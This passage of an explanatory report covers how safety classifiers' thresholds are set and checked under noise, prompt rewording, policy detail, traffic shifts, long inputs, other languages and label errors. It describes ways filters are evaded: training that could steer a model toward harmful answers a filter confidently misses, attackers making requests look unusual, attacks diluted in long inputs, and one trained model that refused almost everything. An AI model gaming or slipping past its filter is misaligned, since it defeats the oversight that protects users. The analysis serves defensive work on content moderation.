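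Developers can also apply a guard band to the decision to release a whole system. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) does this for a system that identifies underground rescue zones. One of the system's error rates must stay below 27.9%, half the rate of random guessing, in about 95% of repeated runs. The factor of a half is a judgement about how much margin is enough and is not calculated from the measurement noise.

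### Using uncertainty as a second input

When some scores are noisier than others, a single threshold treats reliable and unreliable scores the same way. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates to Improve Classifier Performance* (Arora, Merugu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different threshold for each level of uncertainty. The paper focuses mainly on uncertainty due to a lack of similar training examples, which differs from variation between runs but has a similar effect on what a score means.

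In the simplest case, they show that the expected share of positives among items of a given kind is

(S + ξλ) / (1 + λ)

where S is the share of positives among similar training examples, ξ is the share of positives overall, and λ is large when there are few similar examples. Suppose S is 90% and ξ is 1%. With plenty of examples and λ = 0.1, the expected share is 82%. With few examples and λ = 1, it is 46%. The less evidence there is behind a score, the closer the operator should assume the true figure is to the overall average.

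The method divides labelled data into groups by uncertainty, then searches for the combination of thresholds that catches the most positives at a required precision. Arora and colleagues tested it on three datasets, none from safety filters, and it caught 25–40% more positives at high precision than a threshold on the score alone.

The same idea works for noise between runs if σ varies from item to item and the operator can estimate it. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false positives, as in the running example, the best threshold is 2.27 for exchanges without noise, 2.46 for those with σ = 0.5 and about 3.0 for those with σ = 1.

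Setting a separate threshold for each uncertainty level takes labelled examples at every level, and harmful examples are scarce. If the filter requires a higher score before it acts on uncertain items, attackers could also get a more lenient threshold by making their requests look unusual enough to raise the uncertainty. An operator worried about this could send uncertain items to a further check instead.

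### Storing one decision per item

The operator could also store the filter's decision for each text and reuse it when the same text arrives again. Two users who send the same text then get the same decision, and a reviewer can reproduce it later. Retrying also becomes less useful, since resending a blocked text no longer gives it another chance to pass because of noise.

Storing a decision for reuse makes decisions consistent without making them more accurate. An exchange 0.05 below the threshold still has a 31% chance of being flagged on its first run, and a stored flag would apply to every user who sends it. Averaging several runs before storing a borderline decision makes sense, as does letting users appeal. The operator also has to discard stored decisions whenever the classifier or the policy changes.

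Exact matching solves only a small part of the problem, because changing one character creates a new item. An output classifier receives new text whenever the model writes a new answer, so the operator would have to store the answer as well, or apply the decision to the whole request.

### Training the model to avoid the threshold

The remedies so far take the distribution of scores as given. The disagreement formula suggests also reducing f, the density of items at the threshold. OIML similarly notes that a manufacturing process that rarely produces items near the limit leaves less room for wrong decisions. An operator can't control what users write, but a developer can train the AI model to write answers that are easy for the output filter to classify.

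Ball and Haupt call their version of this Boundary Guidance. Developers often train a model to avoid being filtered, which can teach it to write answers that score just below the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Ball and Haupt instead reward answers for scoring far from the threshold in either direction. The reward for an answer y to a request x is

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

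where u is a helpfulness score from another model, t is the filter's probability that the answer is unsafe, and 0.5 is the threshold. A clearly safe answer reaches the user, and the filter can easily stop a clearly unsafe one.

A short theorem supports the reward. Suppose that as the score rises, the value of refusing never falls and the value of letting an answer through never rises, and that the two values are equal at the threshold. The combined system of model and filter is then least useful at the threshold, because the value of the better option can't fall as the score moves away in either direction. The two values are equal at the threshold only if it is well chosen, and the default of 0.5 may not be.

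The experiments used Llama Guard 2 as the filter and 7,880 prompts as training data, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4.1 graded what users would see after filtering, with refusals counting as harmless but unhelpful. The table compares each model before and after training, with the same filter in place.

| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
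|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

Harmfulness fell for all four models. Helpfulness improved in the smallest model and changed little in the others. The results are encouraging, but they come from a single training run per model. The grades also don't directly measure how many fewer answers scored near the threshold, or whether repeated runs agreed more often.

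The method's results depend heavily on the filter. When Ball and Haupt rewarded the 7B model only for distance from the threshold, helpfulness held up with Llama Guard 2 but fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with the smaller ShieldGemma. The same reward made the 0.5B model refuse almost everything. Another variant rewarded clearly unsafe answers to unsafe requests, so that the filter could catch them more easily. The models then wrote more explicit harmful answers, some of which got past the filter, and harmfulness rose for three of the four models.

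A filter that is confidently wrong is a more basic problem. The reward depends only on how far the score is from 0.5, so a harmful answer that the filter scores at 0.01 earns the model as much as a harmless one with the same score. Training could therefore make decisions more stable by shifting the model toward harmful answers that the filter consistently misses. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this risk but leave open what happens when the operator replaces the filter after training. It is also unclear what happens when the operator moves the threshold, because answers trained to stay away from 0.5 may cluster around a new threshold of 0.9.

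## How the wording of the threshold and the prompt changes error rates

When the classifier is a language model, its prompt partly determines where the threshold lies. Suppose that rewording the prompt adds 1 to the log-odds of harm for every exchange. In the running example, log-odds rise by 3 for each unit of score, so the rewording has the same effect as lowering the threshold by a third of a unit. If an operator had set the threshold at 3.09 to keep false positives at 0.1%, it would now act like a threshold of 2.76. The filter would flag about 2,900 benign exchanges a day instead of 1,000, and catch 60 harmful ones instead of 46. The operator could undo this by raising the threshold. But a rewording can also change which exchanges score higher than others, and no threshold can undo that.

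Operators may edit a prompt to tidy up its wording without meaning to change any decision, to add rules and exceptions to the policy, or to make the filter more lenient by replacing "possibly harmful" with "clearly harmful".

### Rewording that should change nothing

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text. All 15 prompts told the model to begin its answer with U for unsafe or S for safe, and the score was calculated from the logits of those two tokens. Five prompts allowed only the letter, and the others also allowed a short explanation after it. Because the score comes from the first token, before any explanation, allowing one should not change the score.

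The wording of the prompt changed scores a lot, which an operator who always uses the same prompt would never notice. The standard deviation of an item's scores across 15 prompts averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark. An item that scores 0.2 under eight prompts and 0.8 under the other seven has a standard deviation of 0.30. About 87% of the variance was between prompts with the same output format, so it came from differences as small as "Decide whether" versus "Classify".

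The researchers also sorted the items by how much their scores varied. The prompts gave the wrong verdict 44–53% of the time in the tenth that varied most, compared with 13–40% in the tenth that varied least. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because when the prompts split evenly on whether an item is unsafe, half of them must be wrong. The error rate among the most stable items is more informative, since it shows that a verdict can stay the same under nearly every rewording and still be wrong. Sending items with average scores close to 0.5 to human review removed the most errors more often than sending those whose scores varied most.

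An operator without labelled data can average the scores from several prompts. The averaged score from all 15 prompts had a lower log loss than the best single prompt, chosen with hindsight, in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Because averaging pulls extreme scores towards the middle, the averaged score's log loss can never be higher than the mean log loss of the individual prompts, but this does not guarantee that it will beat the best one. Averaging improved ranking less consistently, giving a larger area under the ROC curve than the median prompt in only 9 of the 14 combinations.

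Running 15 prompts on all traffic is expensive. If each extra run costs as much as 0.01 false positives, the 14 extra runs would cost as much as 140,000 false positives a day in the running example, about four times the cost of all the errors at the best single threshold. An operator could use fewer prompts, since three gave about 60% of the improvement in log loss and five gave 76%, or average over prompts only for inputs that score near the threshold.

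One prompt can be enough when labelled data is available. Weng and colleagues used about 8,100 labelled images from one benchmark to choose the best pairing of prompt and calibration method, such as temperature or Platt scaling. They also calibrated the average of the 15 prompts on the same images. The table shows the log loss, averaged over the seven models, on new images from that benchmark and on a different benchmark.

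| Method | Prompts per item | Log loss, same benchmark | Log loss, different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 prompts, uncalibrated | 15 | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| One prompt, chosen and calibrated | 1 | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Average of 15 prompts, calibrated | 15 | 0.566 | 0.651 |

The single calibrated prompt was best on familiar data for all seven models, but the calibrated average across prompts was best on the different benchmark for six of them. The likely reason is that the effects of a prompt's wording vary between datasets, and averaging reduces some of that variation. On the different benchmark, the uncalibrated average had a higher log loss than scoring every item 0.5 (0.69), although it still ranked items better than chance.

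Choosing a prompt by its uncalibrated log loss can favor prompts that separate harmful from benign items poorly. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3, harmful items tended to score lower than benign ones under the chosen prompts, which had the lowest log loss only because the models were less confident with them. At thresholds meant to cap false positives at 5%, prompts chosen by log loss caught 17.2% of harmful items on average. Prompts chosen by how many harmful items they caught under the cap caught 30.7%, about the same as the average of all 15 prompts. An operator with a cap should therefore choose the prompt by its miss rate at that cap.

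Hu tested two changes to the Safety-Flag prompt on four models and three test sets. One paraphrased the instructions, and the other swapped the answer letters, so that A meant "do not flag" instead of "flag". Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate, followed by the miss rate.

| Model and test set | Original prompt | Paraphrase | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97%, 0% | 49%, 1% | 33%, 3% |
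| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 68%, 21% | 45%, 24% | 36%, 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuard | 12%, 27% | 13%, 30% | 6%, 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26%, 6% | 30%, 6% | 4%, 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard | 25%, 12% | 30%, 7% | 6%, 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3%, 80% | 6%, 50% | 73%, 2% |

The paraphrase halved Llama's false positives on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, and barely changed Qwen's results. Swapping the letters turned Gemma from over-flagging to under-flagging on two of the three test sets, and turned OLMo from under-flagging to over-flagging on the same two. This pattern is consistent with Gemma being biased toward the letter A and OLMo toward B. If a model adds a constant amount to the log-odds of one letter, this bias raises the log-odds of "flag" under one version of the prompt and lowers them by the same amount under the other. Averaging the log-odds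 from the two versions should therefore cancel the bias, but requires a second query.

When Hu swapped the letters for Llama on WildGuard, false positives and misses both fell. Shifting the threshold alone can't reduce both, so Llama probably also ranked the items better with the new prompt.

### More detailed policies

An operator can also give the model more of the policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this with ModerationBench, 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they labelled themselves. Their shortest prompt contained 242 words of label definitions. Longer prompts added 1,574 words of community guidelines, 1,198 words of detailed rules and exceptions, or both. One exception allows crude language about a situation or an object when it doesn't attack anyone.

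With only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The community guidelines also reduced flagging in most models, but adding them to the detailed rules increased it slightly.

The higher F1 doesn't prove that the rules helped the models tell harmful posts from benign ones. Only 2.7% of the randomly chosen posts were harmful, and at that base rate a filter that flags too much raises its F1 just by flagging less. With the running example's bell curves and the same base rate, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 cuts the share of posts flagged from 9.0% to 4.5% and raises F1 from 0.43 to 0.63. Comparing the prompts at the same flag rate would have shown whether the rules did more than this.

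Even the best result would be poorly suited to automatic refusals. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 67% of the harmful posts in the random sample with a precision of 55%, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.5%. In the running example, that would mean about 15,000 false flags a day. The sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so the 67% figure is very uncertain.

Extra detail made little difference on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Most of these were clear violations, and F1 was high with every prompt. Wording mostly affects borderline items, as noise does.

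Exceptions also create new borderline cases. When Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and Qwen3.5 labeled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Although the policy had 177 rules and principles, they agreed only modestly (Cohen's kappa was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

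Guard models trained on a fixed list of harms may follow a new policy less well than general-purpose models do. Under its own policy, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% of a set of harmless posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets. Giving it Bluesky's policy reduced this to 4.5% and raised its F1 on random posts from 0.14 to 0.24. Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model, had an F1 of 0.44 with the same policy.

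In the same study, Shieldstral, a guard model designed to follow new policies, flagged 34% of random posts. This comparison seems unfair because every benign post had ten chances to be flagged. The researchers asked Shieldstral ten separate questions about each post and flagged it if any score reached the default threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold might have removed many of the false positives.

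### Definitions that change the explanation more than the decision

Some rules depend on information that the text may not contain. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves to express pride or closeness. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether models could distinguish this use from derogatory use in 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. The study compared a prompt that only described the task with one that also defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

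Without definitions in the prompt, the models' explanations mentioned features of the posts, such as emojis, hashtags and power relations. With definitions, the explanations mostly repeated the wording of the prompt, whichever verdict the model had given. The word "reclamatory", which only the longer prompt contained, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

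Adding the definitions raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation systems, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat, because most of the labels those two changed had been right. Agreement with the annotators remained low. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a filter that labeled every post "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only two systems did better, both with the definitions.

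Part of the disagreement may come from the labels. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the task Chance and Chang describe for the models doesn't include this assumption. A model that sees only the text often can't tell who wrote it, and a better definition wouldn't help with that.

These results suggest that explanations are an unreliable way to check whether a model has applied a rule. Counting errors on labelled posts would show an operator that adding a definition had increased Llama 3's errors, but an operator who only saw the definition quoted in every explanation could easily conclude that the change had worked.

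Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the improvement to lower scores overall, because the model had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, and note that it could now miss more real abuse. If lower scores explain the improvement, raising the threshold would have achieved much the same. But the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, so the statement may also have helped to separate the two groups a little.

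### Words for a threshold

An operator might deliberately shift the threshold by telling the model to flag only content that is "likely" or "clearly" harmful. The result depends on what probability the model attaches to the word and on how common it expects harm to be. Suppose "possibly" means a probability of at least 10%, "likely" at least 50% and "clearly" at least 90%. The table shows what a model that reasoned perfectly from these meanings would do in the running example for two expected base rates of harm.

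| Instruction | Expected base rate | Score threshold | Benign items flagged per day | Harmful items caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly harmful | 1 in 2 | 0.77 | 221,000 | 99 |
| Likely harmful | 1 in 2 | 1.50 | 66,800 | 93 |
| Clearly harmful | 1 in 2 | 2.23 | 12,800 | 78 |
| Possibly harmful | 1 in 10,000 | 3.84 | 62 | 20 |
| Likely harmful | 1 in 10,000 | 4.57 | 2 | 6 |
| Clearly harmful | 1 in 10,000 | 5.30 | 0 | 1 |

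The assumed base rate affects error rates more than the threshold's wording does. When told to flag only clear cases, a model that assumes half of all exchanges are harmful catches 78 of the 100 harmful ones, while a model that uses the true base rate catches one. The model doesn't have the base rate for a particular service unless the operator supplies it, and even then it may not use the figure correctly.

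Ordinary words don't express probabilities as low as a filter for rare harm needs. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false positives, the filter should act at a probability of 0.1%, and most people take "possibly" to mean something much higher. The operator could write "flag this if there is even a one in a thousand chance that it is harmful", but a model with badly calibrated probabilities would still apply the wrong threshold.

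Courts have a similar problem with standards of proof. Kagehiro and Stanton (1985), in *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof*, gave mock jurors the standards either in legal language or as probabilities. Stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for the plaintiff, as intended, when they were stated as probabilities, but not reliably when they were stated in legal language. This suggests that people apply a number more consistently than a phrase such as "clear and convincing", but it is weak evidence about language models.

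The prompt experiments on safety classifiers also don't show how much a filter's error rates change when "likely" is replaced with "clearly", because none of them changed only the word that sets the threshold. Weng and colleagues kept the strictness the same in all 15 prompts, Hu paraphrased the whole instruction, Majumdar and colleagues added guidelines and rules, and Chance and Chang added definitions.

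If the classifier returns a score, the operator can keep the question neutral and unchanged and adjust only the numerical threshold. Raising the threshold never increases the share of items flagged, but a more lenient-sounding prompt might. If the model returns only a verdict, as the prompted Gemini models did, wording is the main control. The operator can write several versions of the prompt, measure both error rates for each on labelled examples, and keep the one with the lowest total error, weighted by how much each kind of error matters. Descriptions of what belongs at each level are probably a better starting point than adverbs, since FlexGuard's written boundaries worked almost as well as calibrated thresholds.

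### Deciding by labelled precedents

An operator can show the classifier past decisions instead of describing the boundary in words. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models short label definitions with ten example posts for each label and ten safe ones. Examples close to the average for their label worked best. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.59 on random posts with examples, compared with 0.60 with the full written policy, but it cost 2.7 times as much to run because the examples made the prompts much longer.

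The choice of examples also moves the threshold. Gemma 4 caught 67% of harmful posts when given the written policy and 92% when given typical examples instead, but its precision fell from 42% to 31%. When the researchers chose the examples most similar to the post under review, the models flagged too many posts. One possible reason is that most of the examples were violations, so a harmless post appeared next to many similar posts that Bluesky had labelled.

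Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, go further and let the precedents decide. Their system, developed at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, works in these steps:

1. A trained model turns each post into a structured summary that keeps the riskiest passages word for word.
2. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure how similar two posts are.
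3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 labelled posts.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own label, but only if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold stored with that case.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

The operator can change the policy by relabeling the affected cases, without changing the models or prompts. A moderator can also see which precedents led to a decision, and these are easier to check than an explanation a model writes afterwards.

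CaseLaw was tested on posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four risk levels. A revised policy with new exceptions changed the labels of 20% of the posts. CaseLaw's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while a fine-tuned language model's fell from 77.2% to 65.1%.

Much of this advantage probably comes from the new labels. If the changes were spread evenly, moderators had to relabel about 8,000 cases in the library, and the researchers don't report retraining the fine-tuned model on the same information. They also built the benchmark from their own company's platform.

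CaseLaw still sets a threshold for every case, using a validation set to balance the share of violating posts caught against false positives on safe ones. If the policy changes, the labels in the validation set change too, so the operator may have to reset many of the thresholds. The mix of cases also affects the outcome, because a label with many cases in the library can win votes simply by being common. Under the original policy, CaseLaw assigned some level of risk to about 12% of safe posts, far too many for a filter that refuses automatically.

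### Measuring the threshold again

Wording is most useful for specifying what the policy covers. If a platform allows swearing at a broken printer, for example, the prompt has to include that exception, because raising the threshold enough to allow it would also let through real abuse. But the operator can't predict from the text of a rule how much it will change the error rates, or be sure that it will reduce the errors it was meant to reduce.

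An operator with a cap on false positives can check a new prompt with little effort. They can run the old and new prompts on 10,000 recent unlabelled exchanges, compare how many each one flags, and use the order-statistic method to choose a new threshold from the new prompt's scores.

When both prompts are set to the same flag rate, people need to label only the exchanges that just one prompt flags to see which prompt makes fewer false positives. To measure misses, the operator also has to run the new prompt on known harmful examples. If it catches fewer of them than the old prompt at the same false positive rate, it is a worse classifier for that kind of harm, even if its wording seems clearer.

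The same checks are necessary when the operator replaces the model and keeps the prompt, since the paraphrase that halved Llama's false positives on XSTest barely changed Qwen's. Even with the same model and prompt, a threshold may not keep false positives within the limit on new data. When Weng and colleagues applied thresholds set on one benchmark to another, false positives exceeded their limit.

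## Whether measured error rates hold on new traffic

Every method of setting a threshold relies on measurements from past data. An operator can get those measurements wrong through a counting mistake, a small sample or bad labels. Even accurate measurements stop applying when the traffic changes, and careful measurement before launch can't prevent that.

### Counting errors at the actual threshold

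Measuring the false positive rate at a threshold only requires counting the benign test items the filter flags. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found that published rates for DonkeyRail came from a different calculation. DonkeyRail is a public classifier that tries to catch malicious instructions spreading from one AI email assistant to another. It compares an assistant's reply with the emails the assistant has read, using up to three measures of text overlap.

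DonkeyRail reported a false positive rate of 50.0% for one version of the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, but a direct count gives 23 out of 1,500 benign items, or 1.5%. The evaluation software listed error rates only at scores that occurred in the test data, and it estimated the rate at 0.5 by drawing a straight line between the nearest scores on either side. This version of the classifier makes a single split on one overlap measure, so it can give only two scores. Suppose they are 0.98 and 0. A threshold of 0.98 flags 1.5% of benign items, and a threshold of 0 flags all of them. Since 0.5 is about halfway between the two scores, the software calculated a rate about halfway between 1.5% and 100%. But no item scores between 0 and 0.98, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the same items as one of 0.98.

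In the running example, that is the difference between 500,000 false flags a day and 15,300. Most of the gap comes from having so few distinct scores. For the version that uses all three overlap measures, the rate moved only from 2.2% to 1.9%. Counting directly changed at least one of the two error rates for all 21 versions, but it left the area under the ROC curve unchanged, so checking the area would not have revealed the mistake. Guard models that write out their reasoning are worth checking for the same problem, because nearly all of their scores can be 0 or 1.

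Interpolating between points on the ROC curve is a legitimate way to compare classifiers at equal false positive rates, as Weng and colleagues do. A filter would achieve the interpolated rates by switching at random between two thresholds, but may not with one fixed threshold. In one of their tests, Llama 3.2 gave so many images the same score after recalibration that the best threshold under a 5% false positive limit flagged only 2.5% of the safe training images.

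### Thresholds tuned on small samples

A threshold chosen because it did well on a sample will usually do worse on new data. Some of its success comes from quirks of the sample, such as a few harmful items that happened to score high. If an operator has 20 harmful examples and sets the threshold just below the lowest score, the measured miss rate is zero, but on average 1 in 21 new harmful items, or 4.8%, will score below that threshold.

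*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) used simulated medical tests to measure how much accuracy is overestimated when the cutoff is chosen and evaluated on the same data. For each sample, the researchers chose the cutoff that maximised the share of sick people detected plus the share of healthy people cleared. When both true shares were 84%, samples of 40 people gave estimates of about 90%, and samples of 200 gave 86%. An error rate of 16% therefore looked like about 10% in the smaller samples. Methods that smooth the data or assume a particular score distribution reduced the bias but performed worse when their assumptions were wrong.

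*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports a similar bias for a depression questionnaire. The best cutoff in the whole population was 8, but samples of 100 people produced "best" cutoffs from 2 to 21 and overstated the share of depressed people detected by 6.4 percentage points. With 1,000 people, the cutoffs ranged from 5 to 11 and the overstatement was 1.8 points. The measured share of people without depression whom the test cleared stayed within a point of the true value, probably because most participants were not depressed. A filter's developer should expect the same imbalance, with measured miss rates that are too low because harmful examples are scarce.

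Using a cutoff of 8 from the start removed the bias because the sample played no part in choosing it. Choosing the threshold on one set of examples and measuring its errors on another also removes the bias, but it uses up data. If the operator in the example above finds another 20 harmful items and the filter misses two, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 32%.

Kramár and colleagues used one dataset to choose the best of 100 training runs for each type of probe and a separate test set to measure its error. Another run often did much better on the test set than the one they had chosen.

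### Moving a threshold to another benchmark

Even with a large sample and an honest count, a measured error rate applies only to the kind of traffic in the sample. Weng and colleagues tested what happens when the traffic changes. For each of seven models, they chose the threshold that caught the most unsafe images in one benchmark while flagging at most 5% of safe ones. On new images from the same benchmark, the false positive rate averaged 5.4–6.0%, depending on how they chose the prompt. The table gives the false positive rates when they used the same thresholds on a second benchmark.

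| Model | Average of 15 prompts | Single prompt with the lowest log loss | Single prompt with the most caught at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.6% | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.0% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 19.8% | 11.3% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.0% | 31.1% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 21.0% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| MiniCPM-V | 25.0% | 52.1% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 16.4% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
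| Average | 17.4% | 17.4% | 16.2% |

Averaging scores across prompts narrowed the range of rates, but the average rate was still more than three times the limit. Recalibrating the averaged scores kept them in the same order and changed none of the 127,428 decisions that Weng and colleagues compared.

The low false positive rates in the table are no more reassuring than the high ones. With one prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B had a false positive rate of 0.4% but caught only 0.2% of unsafe items. An operator who checked only that false positives were within the limit would have approved a filter that misses almost all unsafe items.

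Resetting the threshold would solve part of the problem. With averaged prompts, the models caught more unsafe items on the second benchmark than on the first (40.7% compared with 29.7%), because the old thresholds flagged items too readily there. When Weng and colleagues compared the benchmarks at a false positive rate of exactly 5% on each, the models caught 26.8% on the first and 21.2% on the second. The models therefore also ranked unsafe items above safe ones less reliably on the second benchmark, which changing the threshold can't fix.

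This was a big change in traffic, because the classifier judges an image alone in the first benchmark and an image together with a written request in the second. A service whose topics drift from month to month would probably see smaller errors, but one that adds image uploads to a text product could see errors this large.

Xiao found a similar failure after a less drastic change. Two language models wrote harmless email replies, half of which quoted an email or reused a template at the user's request. For each model, Xiao set a DonkeyRail threshold high enough to flag none of that model's 192 calibration replies. If later replies come from the same distribution, the order-statistic formula limits the false-positive rate to about 1.5% with 95% confidence. With new request templates and email formats, the thresholds flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. In an earlier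 experiment where the calibration and test replies shared request templates, the calibrated threshold flagged none of the test replies.

### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues used short prompts to choose thresholds for their Gemini probes, then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long prompts by adding code repositories to ordinary coding requests and to attacks. The next table compares six of the probes.

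| How the probe combines token scores | False positives, short ordinary prompts | Misses, short attacks | False positives, long ordinary prompts | Misses, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Weighted average in training, highest scores in use | 1.9% | 8.4% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores in training and use | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
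| Highest average within a short window (selected probe) | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in the training data | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

On short prompts, the error rates give little hint of what happens on long ones. A probe that averages over tokens dilutes a short attack with hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. A probe that uses the highest token score has the opposite weakness, because a longer prompt gives it more chances to find a high score by accident. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger the filter 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. (The paper's text says that attention probes flag too much on long inputs, but its results show the reverse.)

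The selected probe averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which avoids most of both problems. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Prompted language models can fail too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones.

A lower threshold on long inputs might let the attention probe catch many of the attacks it missed, since it had no measured false positives there. Kramár and colleagues give results for only one threshold per probe, so the number of additional attacks it would catch is unknown.

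### One threshold for many languages

Language can shift scores in the same way. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three open models in 23 languages. A harmfulness score was built from the models' activations on ten languages that are common online, including English and Chinese. The score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in six languages with little online text, such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba, but harmful prompts in those languages tended to score lower.

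A threshold set on the ten common languages was often badly placed for the other six, especially with Qwen and Llama. Adjusting it with one or two harmful and harmless examples from the target language often improved F1. The study also found that models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in common languages and 43.9% in rare ones, but these figures describe the models' own behaviour, not a filter's threshold.

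F1 combines false positives and misses, so it doesn't show which of them a shared threshold causes. The running example suggests that a shared threshold would mostly cause misses. If all scores in one language are lower by 1, a threshold of 3.09 gives that language a false positive rate of 0.002% instead of 0.1%, and a miss rate of 86% instead of 54%. Users of the language would have no reason to complain, and an operator watching for false refusals would see an improvement. Lowering the threshold to 2.09 for that language alone would restore both rates.

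### Wrong labels near the threshold

Every measured error rate treats the labels as correct. Suppose that a share e of the test items labelled benign are really harmful, and that the filter flags a share R of those. The measured false positive rate is then

(1 − e) × true false positive rate + e × R

If 0.5% of the items labelled benign were actually harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful items at a true false positive rate of 0.1% would have a measured false positive rate of about 0.57%, and a perfect filter's would be 0.5%. With such labels, nobody could show that a filter meets a 0.1% limit, however many items they tested. Benign items labelled harmful inflate the miss rate in the same way. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of their classifiers' poor results.

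Label errors are most harmful near the threshold, where people also find it hard to agree on the right label. Suppose two filters disagree about 100 borderline items, and filter A is right about 60 of them. If the labels are wrong 30% of the time, they will match A on about 54 items and B on about 46. The true lead of 20 items shrinks to 8, and detecting it reliably takes about six times as many items. At an error rate of 50%, the labels contain no information about which filter is better.

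Testing more items doesn't help if the labels share the filter's mistakes. In the DonkeyRail test data, the label depended on whether a reply contained a fixed phrase about role-play. The version with three overlap measures separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.998. Xiao instead checked whether two further AI agents carried out the instruction hidden in the replies, and the area was 0.72 in the main experiment. The two tests used different replies, so the change of label may not explain the whole drop. Xiao also proves that a filter can score perfectly on a substitute label and still get any score, even the worst possible, on the behaviour the developer cares about.

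Having several people label each borderline item removes careless mistakes, at two or three times the cost, but it doesn't settle cases where the policy itself is unclear. An operator can account for those cases by reporting precision as a range. If 30 of 1,000 flagged items are clearly harmful and reviewers dispute another 20, precision is between 3% and 5%. A difference between two filters that falls within such a range is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

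### Running the filter silently

The most direct way to check the false positive rate is to have the filter score live traffic without acting on the scores, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month. In the running example, a threshold of 3.09 produces about 1,050 flags a day. A reviewer who labels 90 items an hour could label them all in about 12 hours, which would establish that the false positive rate is between roughly 0.094% and 0.106%. A longer run is useful mainly because weekends, school terms and product launches change what people ask.

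If the new filter replaces an old one, the old one can keep running during the silent test, and the operator pays only for the extra computing. If there is no old filter, each day of testing lets through the 46 harmful exchanges that the new one would have stopped. A silent test also can't show how attackers will respond to the new filter, because the filter blocks nothing during the test. The miss rate will probably be higher once attackers can see which attempts fail.

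### Sampling what the filter lets through

Reviewing flagged exchanges does not show how many harmful ones the filter missed. To estimate that number, the operator has to label some unflagged exchanges, almost all of which are harmless. At a threshold of 3.09 in the running example, about one unflagged exchange in 18,600 is harmful, so finding 20 harmful ones in a random sample would take about 4,100 hours of labelling.

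Sampling more heavily just below the threshold is much cheaper, as the next table shows.

| Score | Benign exchanges per day | Harmful exchanges per day | Exchanges to label per harmful one found |
|---|---|---|---|
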